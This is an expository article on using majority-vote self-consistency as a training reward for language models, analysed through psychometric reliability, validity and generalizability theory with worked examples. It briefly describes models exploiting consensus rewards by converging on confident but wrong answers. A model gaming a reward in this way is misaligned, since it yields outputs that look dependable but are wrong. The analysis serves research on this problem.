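# Self-consistency as a training reward, and the gap between reliability and validity

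## How agreement between a model's answers became a training reward

In work on language models, self-consistency is agreement among several answers that one model gives to the same question. Researchers first used it to choose an answer, by asking the model the question many times and taking the most common reply. Since 2025, several groups have also used it in training, rewarding each reply that matches the most common one. Because this reward is calculated without an answer key, it is the same whether training makes the model right more often or only makes it repeat itself more often.

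### Sampling and voting

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question always gets the same reply. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so replies differ from run to run. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ. Lowering it makes the most probable tokens even more likely to be drawn.

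On problems that take several steps, models usually write a reasoning trace before the final answer. A small program then extracts the answer and ignores the trace.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used agreement between a model's answers to choose its final answer. They sampled 40 replies to each question, extracted the final answers and chose the most frequent. This is usually called the majority answer, even when fewer than half of the samples give it. In one of their examples, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to work out how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's model PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled replies reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60 and the other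 by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20 from that.

Voting is based on the idea that correct traces reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 percent with no change to the model. The much weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1 to 7.3 percent.

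Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to the whole reply, adjusted for length. That made almost no difference (74.1 percent), because the model gave nearly equal probabilities to right and wrong replies. The vote count therefore provided information that the model's probability for any single reply did not. But voting counts only final answers, so it misses errors in the reasoning behind them. When PaLM-540B was asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States, one reply compared two slightly wrong population figures and reached the correct answer, "no", which counts as much as a "no" based on the right figures.

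Near the end of the paper, the group suggested training the model further on the answers chosen by vote, so that it could do in one run what had taken 40 runs.

### Reinforcement learning with an answer key

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own output. In the simplest version for maths, the score is a gold reward: 1 for a sample whose final answer matches a trusted reference answer, and 0 for any other. Training then shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey, give the standard form of the update:

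$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}(q,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid q)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives reply $a$ to question $q$. Moving the parameters along the gradient of its logarithm makes that reply more probable. The advantage $\hat{A}$ sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction.

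An advantage compares a reward with some baseline. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of replies to the same question and uses their mean reward instead. For reply $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

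where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Whether a reply counts as good thus depends on how the others in its group did.

All of this needs a trusted answer for every training question. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare their label-free method with maths models developed using 1,400 to 3.1 million labelled examples. Money can buy more labels, but only up to a point, because answers become harder to obtain as models approach expert ability, as Ding (2026) notes in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) expect that obtaining trusted answers will become increasingly infeasible once models match or pass human specialists. Yang and colleagues add that human evaluators may need a model's help just to find the errors in such difficult work. The most ambitious hope for training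 without trusted answers appears in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which describes future systems that keep improving "even as they approach or surpass the limits of human oversight".

### The majority answer in place of the key

Zuo and colleagues kept the machinery of reinforcement learning and replaced the reference answer with the majority answer. They call the method test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. If $\hat{y}$ is the majority answer in a group and $y_i$ the final answer of sample $i$, the majority-vote reward is

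$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i = \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that in one training step the model produces eight samples for the problem about Henry's ride, with final answers 25, 25, 40, 25, 15, 25, 40 and 25. The majority answer is 25, with five votes, so those five samples each get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0.

The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625. Subtracting it leaves +0.375 for each sample in the majority and −0.625 for each of the others. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, about 0.484, which gives advantages of about +0.77 and −1.29. The update makes the five majority samples more probable and the other three less probable. Because the advantages sum to zero, each of the three is weighted more heavily than each of the five.

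In the basic form of GRPO, every token in a reply gets the advantage of that reply, so a trace that reached 25 through two errors that cancelled out gets the same advantage per token as a sound one. GRPO also clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability very far in one update, and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

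After each update, the model samples new replies and the vote is repeated, so the label can change during training. Earlier self-training methods usually took the vote once, from the original model, and trained on the winning answers. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 replies per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. In their best-known result, a seven-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics contest, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent.

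Now suppose the majority answer is wrong. Five samples give 40, two give the correct answer, 25, and one gives 15. The arithmetic is the same as before, so each reply ending in 40 gets +0.77, and the two correct replies get −1.29 each. With a gold reward, the same eight samples would have a mean reward of 0.25, and the two correct replies would get about +1.73 each while the other six got −0.58. On this question, the majority-vote reward makes the correct replies less likely, while a gold reward would make them more likely.

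When all the answers in a group agree, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero, as Ding points out. The question then contributes nothing to that update, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

### Other rewards without labels

Voting belongs to a larger family of rewards, which He and colleagues divide into two types. Ensemble-based rewards compare several replies to the same question. Certainty-based rewards use token probabilities to measure the model's confidence in each reply separately.

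Majority voting is an ensemble-based reward, as is the method in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), which clusters replies by meaning and favours those in the larger clusters. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* uses a certainty-based reward called self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution, where every token is equally likely. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and it is zero when one token has all the probability.

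| Reward | What scores high | Replies needed to score one | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer equal to the most frequent one | Several | Zuo and colleagues |
| Semantic cluster | A meaning that many replies in the group share | Several | *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform, on average over the reply | One | *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* |
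| Low entropy | Next-token probabilities with little spread, on average over the reply | One | *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* |

The cluster reward works like a vote with partial credit. In the first group of eight above, a reply ending in 25 would get a reward of 5/8, one ending in 40 would get 2/8, and the one ending in 15 would get 1/8. Clustering also works for free-form answers, whereas a plain vote requires final answers that a program can extract and compare, which is one reason so much of the evidence on majority-vote rewards comes from mathematics.

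Every method in the table assumes that agreement or confidence goes together with being right. The developers of these methods know that this is an assumption. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* warns that a model could exploit the reward by settling on confident but wrong answers in the most frequent clusters. Yang and colleagues write that consensus rewards in general carry "no independent guarantee of correctness".

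### Three ways to count correct answers

Whether training has helped depends partly on the metric. One metric is pass@1, the accuracy of a single sampled reply. Zuo and colleagues estimated it by drawing several replies per question, usually 16, and taking the share that were correct.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. Researchers who generate computer programs made it a common measure, since a programmer with good tests can discard the failures and keep the one program that works. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an unbiased way to estimate it. Draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

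$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ all turn out to be wrong.

Maj@k is the accuracy of the majority answer among $k$ samples, which is what Wang and colleagues improved by voting.

These measures can give very different scores for the same replies. In the group where five samples gave 40 and only two gave the correct 25, pass@1 is 2/8, or 0.25, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79, and pass@8 is 1. Maj@8 is 0. The model can evidently find the right answer, but a majority vote selects 40 instead, and a person without an answer key has no way to pick out the right one.

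The gap between the measures also helps show how training improved a model. *DeepSeekMath* compared its model before and after reinforcement learning and found that maj@k had risen on two sets of maths problems but pass@k had not. The paper concluded that training had mostly promoted correct answers the model could already produce, and had added little fundamental ability. The rewards in that training were derived from real answer labels. A method that learns only from the model's own votes has even less access to new information, so a higher pass@1 after such training could easily come from sharpening, which concentrates probability on answers the model already preferred.

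Sharpening helps on questions where the model's preferred answer is correct. In the limit, the model gives one fixed answer to each question. Pass@1, pass@k and maj@k then all equal the share of questions where that answer is correct. The majority-vote reward is 1 on every question, even when that answer is wrong.

Someone training without an answer key would have trouble telling whether the model was becoming more accurate or only more consistent. When labels are missing, Zuo and colleagues propose monitoring the entropy of the model's output, the majority-vote reward and the share of samples that give the most common answer. All three track agreement or confidence. In published experiments, researchers hold a key in reserve and can check accuracy afterwards, but the case for these rewards is strongest when no key exists.

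In late 2026 it was still unclear whether rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own answers teaches it correct answers or only stable ones. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) starts from the question of whether training for self-certainty brings lasting gains in reasoning, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no formal framework for when to trust a model's own labels. Psychometrics, the science of testing, has long separated reliability, whether a measurement repeats, from validity, whether it supports the conclusion drawn from it. A majority-vote reward is based on reliability in this sense.

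## What reliability and validity mean, and how they come apart

The psychometric theory of repeatable measurement began with a 1904 paper by the psychologist Charles Spearman. Its simplest version, classical test theory, is enough to explain how a measurement can repeat almost perfectly and still be wrong.

### True scores and errors

Imagine that someone takes a test, then an equivalent version of it, then another, without end and without learning anything along the way. Classical test theory calls the average of all those scores the person's true score, and the gap between the true score and any single observed score is the error. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, write the score of person $p$ on version $f$ as

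$$X_{pf} = T_p + E_{pf}$$

where $T_p$ is the true score and $E_{pf}$ the error. Over endless versions, each person's errors average zero. If errors are also unrelated to true scores, the variance of observed scores across a group of people splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2(X) = \sigma^2(T) + \sigma^2(E)$$

Reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

$$\rho_{XX'} = \frac{\sigma^2(T)}{\sigma^2(X)}$$

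The symbol $\rho_{XX'}$ stands for the correlation between two equivalent versions of a test, $X$ and $X'$. The versions share only the true scores, so their correlation equals this ratio. Testers can therefore estimate reliability even though nobody can observe a true score.

Suppose the weights of a group of people have a standard deviation of 10 kg, or a variance of 100, and a bathroom scale adds random error with a variance of 10. The scale's reliability for this group is 100/110, or 0.91. If everyone stepped on it twice, the two sets of readings would correlate at about that value.

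Testers have to decide what counts as a repetition of a test. If people take the same test twice, some weeks apart, the correlation reflects changes between the two occasions, and perhaps people's memory of their first answers, but not the luck of getting one set of questions instead of another. If they take two different versions on the same day, the correlation reflects the choice of questions but not changes over time. Lee and Harris write that the right definition of a repetition depends on what the tester wants to conclude. An extension called generalizability theory handles several such conditions, called facets, at once.

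### Errors that recur

The name "true score" is misleading, because a true score is an average over repetitions and need not equal the real value of what is being measured. Suppose the scale reads 3 kg high for everybody. The average of endless weighings, and so each person's true score, is then their real weight plus 3 kg. The two variances are still 100 and 10, so reliability is still 0.91. The correlation between readings and real weights also stays the same, because adding 3 kg to every reading does not change the differences between people. To find the error, someone would have to put a known weight on the scale.

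Now suppose the error differs from person to person but is the same each time a person is weighed, perhaps because the reading depends on how people stand and each person always stands the same way. Suppose also that these fixed errors have a variance of 50 and are unrelated to weight. Averaging endless weighings of one person would not remove the fixed error, so it is part of that person's true score. Reliability has therefore risen to (100 + 50)/160, or 0.94, while the correlation between readings and real weights has fallen from 0.95 to 0.79.

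Taking more readings reduces only the random error. Averaging ten readings per person cuts the random variance from 10 to 1, but raises the correlation with real weight only from 0.79 to 0.81. With unlimited readings, the correlation would reach 0.82.

Lee and Harris likewise say that bias in estimates of ability can lower validity but increases reliability, because its variance counts towards true scores. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls unwanted variation of this sort "excess reliable variance". One of Messick's examples is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading skill. Poor readers get marks that are too low for what they know, and would get them again on a retest.

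### How reliability limits validity

In its oldest and narrowest sense, validity is the correlation between a test score $X$ and a criterion $Y$, some outside measure of what the test is meant to capture. Spearman worked out how random error affects such a correlation. If the errors in $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance, so $\sigma(X,Y) = \sigma(T_X,T_Y)$. But they do increase the standard deviations by which one divides to get a correlation. Since $\sigma(T_X)/\sigma(X)$ is the square root of the reliability of $X$, and likewise for $Y$,

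$$\rho_{XY} = \frac{\sigma(T_X,T_Y)}{\sigma(X)\,\sigma(Y)} = \rho(T_X,T_Y)\sqrt{\rho_{XX'}\,\rho_{YY'}}$$

Random error shrinks the observed correlation, an effect called attenuation. If two sets of true scores correlate at 0.90 and the measures have reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.81, the observed correlation will be 0.90 × √0.64 × √0.81, or about 0.65. Spearman's correction for attenuation divides 0.65 by the product of the two square roots, 0.72, to recover the 0.90. The correction works on any pair of noisy measurements, including noisy estimates of the gradients used to train a model.

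The formula also sets a limit. A correlation between true scores cannot exceed 1, and neither can the reliability of the criterion, so

$$\rho_{XY} \le \sqrt{\rho_{XX'}}$$

A test with a reliability of 0.40 can have a correlation of at most about 0.63 with any criterion. The limit is higher than the reliability because reliability is the correlation between two noisy readings, whereas a criterion could in principle be free of noise.

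Averaging two equivalent versions of that test would raise its reliability to 0.57, by a formula that Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, and the limit would rise to 0.76. The actual correlation can be lower than the limit. A tape measure gives adults' heights with a reliability close to 1, so the limit on the correlation between height and skill at algebra is also close to 1, but the actual correlation could be zero.

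The limit also depends on the errors in the test and the criterion being unrelated. A teacher who misjudges a pupil may make the same mistake when marking the test and when writing the report that serves as the criterion. The test and the report can then correlate more highly than the formula permits, partly because both contain the teacher's mistake. Someone who checks a language model's answers with a closely related model runs the same risk.

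### Agreement between similar methods and between different ones

For a trait such as honesty, there is no good criterion to correlate test scores with. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a way to assess validity without one. They defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait through "maximally similar methods", and validity as agreement between two attempts through "maximally different methods". Because methods can be more or less independent of each other, they treated reliability and validity as regions on a continuum. Repeating a test immediately is close to the reliability end. Comparing scores on two halves of a test is a little closer to validity, since the questions are not quite the same.

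Their procedure measures each of several traits by several methods and puts all the correlations in a matrix. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate, and more strongly than measures of different traits do, even when those measures share a method.

Campbell and Fiske found that many published measures failed these tests. In one study from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and a word-association test was used to score the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy had a reliability of 0.82. They correlated at 0.74 with the classmates' ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word-association score for courtesy. Random error explains part of the gap, because the word-association score had a reliability of just 0.28. Correcting for this with Spearman's formula gives $0.13 / \sqrt{0.82 \times 0.28}$, or about 0.27,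 which is still low. The classmates may have been consistently rating mostly how much they liked each child.

Samples in a majority vote come from the same model, with the same parameters and question wording. Only the random draws differ, so the methods are about as similar as two methods can be. Even a small change in method can greatly change a language model's answers. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) describes a study in which GPT models appeared to have human-like moral preferences. When other researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed.

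### The attenuation paradox

According to Spearman's formula, a more reliable test is also more valid if the correlation between true scores stays the same. In 1954 the psychologist Jane Loevinger described cases where that correlation changes, and named the problem the attenuation paradox.

*What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) recounts an analysis by the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker. Suppose all the questions on a test are equally hard, and each becomes more and more reliable. In the limit, anyone who passes one question passes them all, so the only possible scores are zero and full marks. Twenty questions then sort people into the same two groups that one question would.

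Tucker used a model in which the chance of passing a question rises smoothly with ability. Take 20 questions, each of which half the population passes, and let ability follow a normal distribution. As the questions become more consistent with one another, a model of this kind gives:

| Reliability of the test | Correlation of score with ability |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.98 | 0.89 |
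| 1.00 | 0.80 |

Increasing consistency removes noise at first, but past a certain point it mainly removes information, because people of different ability on the same side of the dividing line start to get the same score. The test's validity stays within Spearman's limit in every row, but it falls further and further below that limit.

Psychometricians disagreed about how much the attenuation paradox mattered. Lord (1954) argued in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* that a curvilinear correlation should be used here instead of an ordinary one. This change narrowed the range in which the paradox occurs but did not eliminate it. Lord also thought that people greatly exaggerated how often it arises in practice. According to Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Tucker had accepted the result in theory but advised that "it is safer for the reliabilities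 to be too high".

That advice seems sensible for school tests, since real questions are rarely anywhere near perfectly consistent. But training on a majority-vote reward pushes agreement towards its maximum. The table does not apply directly, because the samples in a vote are not test questions of varying content, but the vote loses information in a similar way. While a model still varies its answers, a split of five to three is a sign of more doubt than a split of eight to none. Once every vote is unanimous, the splits no longer distinguish levels of doubt, and 64 samples contain no more information than one.

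### Whether validity needs reliability, and what validity is

In 1994 the education researcher Pamela Moss asked whether there can be validity without reliability. She was concerned with complex work such as portfolios, where readers who know the context can reach a sound judgement by discussing the work as a whole, even if their separate scores would have differed.

Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that the answer depends on what "reliability" means. Validity can exist without reliability if reliability means particular statistics, such as the correlation between raters, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the conclusion drawn from it. Someone who accepts poor evidence uncritically may happen to reach a correct conclusion, but Mislevy did not consider such a conclusion valid. Li (2003), in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes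 Related to Reliability and Validity*, likewise blamed much of the confusion on inconsistent definitions of reliability.

Moss's point applies to some uses of language models. A model asked for the opening line of a speech may write eight different good ones, so low agreement would not be a sign of poor quality. The point applies much less to a maths problem with one correct answer, because if two samples disagree, at least one is wrong.

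Psychometricians also disagree about validity itself. Messick defines it as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on scores. He treats it as a property of the scores' meaning, not of the test, and counts the consequences of using the scores as part of the evidence. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, defend the simpler view that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

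Lin argues that the causal view poses a problem for personality tests given to language models. A model can consistently produce the sentence "I worry about the future" without having anything for an anxiety score to measure. Correctness in arithmetic does not have this problem, since Henry did ride a definite distance between his stops. But it is still unclear why samples agree. They may agree on 25 because each worked out the distance properly, or on 40 because the model tends to overlook the second stop. Borsboom and colleagues would count agreement as a valid measure of correctness only if being right is what makes the samples agree. Messick, whose account is broader, would also ask what happens when people use agreement as a reward.

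### A vote among samples as a measurement

To apply these ideas to a majority vote, treat questions as the people and samples as repeated versions of the test.

| In testing | In a vote |
|---|---|
| A person who takes the test | A question put to one model |
| Another version of the test | Another sample |
| True score | What the model would answer over endless samples |
| Random error | Variation from one sample to the next |
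| Systematic error | A wrong answer that the model keeps giving |
| Criterion | A trusted reference answer |

One reason the comparison is imperfect is that true scores are averages, while answers are categories. The eight samples 25, 25, 40, 25, 15, 25, 40 and 25 have an average of 27.5, which is neither one of the sampled answers nor a sensible answer to the problem. The most frequent answer over unlimited samples is a better equivalent of the true score.

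Testers face a similar problem when they sort people into categories such as pass and fail. Lee and Harris describe two measures that testers use. Classification consistency is the chance that a person would be placed in the same category if tested again, and classification accuracy is the chance that the category matches the person's true score.

Suppose the model's long-run probabilities match the shares in that group, which are 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8. Two samples then agree with probability (25 + 4 + 1)/64, or 0.47, which corresponds to consistency. A single sample matches the model's most frequent answer with probability 0.625, which corresponds to accuracy and is also the average majority-vote reward. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the model's most frequent answer, even if that answer is wrong. Neither number would change if the five votes had gone to the wrong answer, 40.

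Constant errors also matter more when answers must be exact. A scale that reads 3 kg high is still useful for ranking people by weight, but a model that adds 3 to every answer would get every maths problem wrong, even though its answers would correlate perfectly with the right ones.

Agreement also differs from reliability when a model gives the same answer to every question. A scale stuck at 70 kg always gives the same reading. But its readings do not differ between people, so the true-score variance and the total variance are both zero, and the reliability ratio is undefined. Psychometric reliability requires a measure to distinguish between the things it measures. A majority-vote reward does not require this, so a model that answered 7 to every question would get the full reward each time.

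The comparison is weakest once training begins. Classical test theory assumes that measuring people does not change their true scores, which is why testers worry about practice and fatigue. This assumption is harder to make for language models, even without training. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) notes that models' sensitivity to prompts, context and sampling settings makes it hard to treat their traits as stable. A majority-vote reward adds to the problem because it is meant to change the model's answers.

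Suppose a model answers 40 to the problem about Henry's ride in five of eight samples, and training then rewards that majority answer until the model gives it every time. The later vote is unanimous because of the reward, so it adds no evidence about how far Henry rode. Agreement may therefore be a good guide to correctness before this training and a poor one afterwards, and only a new comparison with trusted answers would reveal the change.

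## Generalizability theory applied to a model's repeated answers

Classical test theory uses a single error term for everything that varies between repetitions. The samples in a majority vote share one model and one wording, but other models and wordings might have been just as acceptable and led to different answers. Generalizability theory separates these sources of variation, so researchers can work out which errors more samples would reduce.

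### Facets and universes

Generalizability theory began with a 1963 paper by Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser, which reinterpreted reliability as how well one can generalize from a single observation to a universe of observations. According to Brennan and Liao's *Generalizability Theory References* (2020), most researchers date the theory from a 1972 monograph by these three and Harinder Nanda.

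*Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) gives the example of a person's weight, recorded at 11 a.m. on the machine in Dr King's office by Nurse Thompson. The investigator might have been equally willing to accept another time that day, another machine of the same type or another observer. Time, machine and observer are called facets. All the combinations the investigator would accept make up the universe of generalization, and the person's average weight over them is the universe score.

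Generalizability theory replaces the true score with the universe score. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, explain that the name changed because people may want to generalize to different universes. For instance, someone studying how weight changes from hour to hour would not want to average over times of day.

In a majority vote, questions take the place of people, and the facets are the sample, the wording and the model. Predicting what one model will answer to one prompt requires generalizing only over samples. But someone who wants to know how far Henry rode between his stops has no special interest in that model or that prompt, and should generalize over wordings and models too.

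A facet is random if the conditions in a study stand for a larger set, and fixed if they are the only ones of interest. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compares seven AI raters with two human raters on the writing of 30 people. It treats raters and writing tasks as random, but the two types of task as fixed.

### Variance components and coefficients

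To apply the theory, researchers first run a generalizability study, or G study, in which they collect scores under many combinations of conditions and estimate how much variance comes from each source. They then use those estimates in a decision study, or D study, to predict how dependable the scores would be under other designs.

Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, works through a science assessment in California. Students did five practical tasks, such as testing lake water to find out why fish were dying, and three raters marked every task from 0 to 4. The variance of a single mark, for person $p$ on task $t$ from rater $r$, is a sum of seven variance components:

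$$\sigma^2(X_{ptr}) = \sigma^2(p) + \sigma^2(t) + \sigma^2(r) + \sigma^2(pt) + \sigma^2(pr) + \sigma^2(tr) + \sigma^2(ptr)$$

| Component | Estimate | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Person, $p$ | 0.298 | Some students do better overall |
| Task, $t$ | 0.092 | Some tasks are harder |
| Rater, $r$ | 0.003 | Some raters are stricter |
| Person by task, $pt$ | 0.493 | Students rank differently on different tasks |
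| Person by rater, $pr$ | 0.000 | Raters rank students differently |
| Task by rater, $tr$ | 0.002 | Raters differ over which tasks are harder |
| Residual, $ptr$ | 0.148 | Everything else |

Researchers estimate such components by analysis of variance. In the simplest design, where everyone takes the same $n_i$ versions of a test, the estimated variance between people is $(MS_p - MS_{res})/n_i$. The mean square $MS_p$ reflects how much people's averages differ, and subtracting the residual mean square $MS_{res}$ removes the differences expected from error alone. The estimates can be unstable with ordinary sample sizes, a problem Shavelson and Webb call the theory's "Achilles heel".

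A D study then asks about averages over $n_t$ tasks and $n_r$ raters. Averaging divides each error component by the number of conditions it varies over. Errors that change the ranking of students make up the relative error:

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2(pt)}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2(pr)}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2(ptr)}{n_t n_r}$$

Absolute error also includes whatever raises or lowers everyone's marks together, such as a hard task:

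$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2(t)}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2(r)}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2(tr)}{n_t n_r}$$

Each kind of error has its own coefficient. The generalizability coefficient uses relative error, and the dependability coefficient uses absolute error:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2(p)}{\sigma^2(p) + \sigma^2(\delta)} \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2(p)}{\sigma^2(p) + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

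Sending a human expert the hundred questions with the least agreement between samples is a relative decision, while accepting every answer that gets at least 75 percent of the votes is an absolute one.

In the California data, five tasks and three raters give coefficients of 0.73 and 0.70. Ten tasks and one rater would give 0.82 and 0.80, with 10 marks per student instead of 15. The extra raters helped little because the error from raters was already small.

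### Hidden facets

Now suppose that every student does the same single task, and the testers report the correlation between two raters. The task is then "effectively hidden and fixed", as Brennan puts it. Each student's particular strength or weakness on that task affects both marks equally, so it counts as part of the universe score:

$$\frac{\sigma^2(p) + \sigma^2(pt)}{\sigma^2(p) + \sigma^2(pt) + \sigma^2(pr) + \sigma^2(ptr)} = \frac{0.791}{0.939} = 0.84$$

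If the testers want to draw conclusions about science tasks in general, the coefficient for one task and one rater is 0.298/0.939, or only 0.32. Brennan notes that this coefficient is the product of two factors, here 0.84 and 0.38. The second factor, 0.298/0.791, is how well one perfectly marked task would represent all the tasks. Adding raters can bring the first factor close to 1 but does not change the second.

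In a majority vote, the samples correspond to the raters, and the model and the wording correspond to the single task. If a model tends to overlook Henry's second stop, either in general or only with a certain wording of the problem, that tendency affects every sample and looks like signal.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the problem with simulated data. Three language models rate how appropriate 120 written requests are, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. Repeated runs with the same model and wording agree very well, with a median Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement) of 0.93. But the generalizability coefficient for one rating is 0.74 when wording and model count as sources of error. Five runs with the same model and wording raise it only to 0.78, whereas four runs spread over two models and two wordings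 raise it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances, so the simulation shows how the calculation works but not how large the variances are for real models.

A hidden facet can also make a coefficient describe something other than what its users suppose. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists, always with the same prompt. On the 180 answers with usable output, 4.72 percent of the model's verdicts were wrong. KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a test rank people, was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu could move KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers varied in quality. Zhu concludes that learning about the judge itself requires trusted labels or a design that varies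 the judge or the wording of its instructions.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Take a large set of questions and one candidate answer to each, such as 25 for the problem about Henry's ride. A sample scores 1 if it gives the candidate answer and 0 if it does not, so the average over several samples is the share that support the candidate. Suppose that half the candidates are correct, and that samples support their candidate half the time overall. The variance of a single score is then 0.25, which splits into these parts:

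| Source | Variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Question, following the truth | 0.07 | Correct candidates get more support |
| Question, error common to all models | 0.03 | Models make some of the same mistakes |
| Question by model | 0.06 | Each model also has mistakes of its own |
| Question by wording | 0.03 | Rewording a question changes the support |
| Residual between samples | 0.06 | Random draws differ |

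The 0.07 corresponds to average support of about 76 percent for correct candidates and 24 percent for wrong ones. All other components are zero, so relative and absolute error are the same.

With $n_m$ models, $n_w$ wordings and $n_s$ samples from each combination, the variance of the average support is

$$V = 0.10 + \frac{0.06}{n_m} + \frac{0.03}{n_w} + \frac{0.06}{n_m n_w n_s}$$

With one model, one wording and one sample, $V$ is 0.25. A second sample from the same model with the same wording shares every component except the residual, so the coefficient over samples is (0.10 + 0.06 + 0.03)/0.25, or 0.76.

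The correlation with truth is lower, at $\sqrt{0.07/V} = \sqrt{0.28} \approx 0.53$, because only the 0.07 is related to whether the candidate is correct.

Sixteen samples reduce the residual from 0.06 to 0.00375, and $V$ falls to 0.19375. The coefficient over samples rises to 0.19/0.19375, or 0.98, but the correlation with truth rises only to 0.60. With unlimited samples, the residual disappears, $V$ is 0.19, the coefficient is 1, and the correlation is 0.61. The 64 samples that Zuo and colleagues took for each vote would also give a correlation of 0.61 in this example.

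Brennan's way of multiplying factors helps to explain the limit. For one sample, the squared correlation with truth is

$$0.28 = \frac{0.19}{0.25} \times \frac{0.10}{0.19} \times \frac{0.07}{0.10}$$

The first factor, 0.76, measures how well one sample represents unlimited samples from this model and wording. Taking more samples improves only this factor. The second, 0.53, measures how well this model and wording represent all models and wordings. The third, 0.70, measures how well the average over all models and wordings follows the truth.

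To improve the second, someone could take one sample from each combination of four models and four wordings. That is still 16 samples, but now

$$V = 0.10 + \frac{0.06}{4} + \frac{0.03}{4} + \frac{0.06}{16} = 0.12625$$

and the correlation with truth is $\sqrt{0.07/0.12625}$, or 0.74. Other ways to use 16 samples give results in between:

| Models | Wordings | Total samples | Coefficient over samples | Correlation with truth |
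|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.760 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.981 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 0.977 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 0.973 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.970 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.84 |

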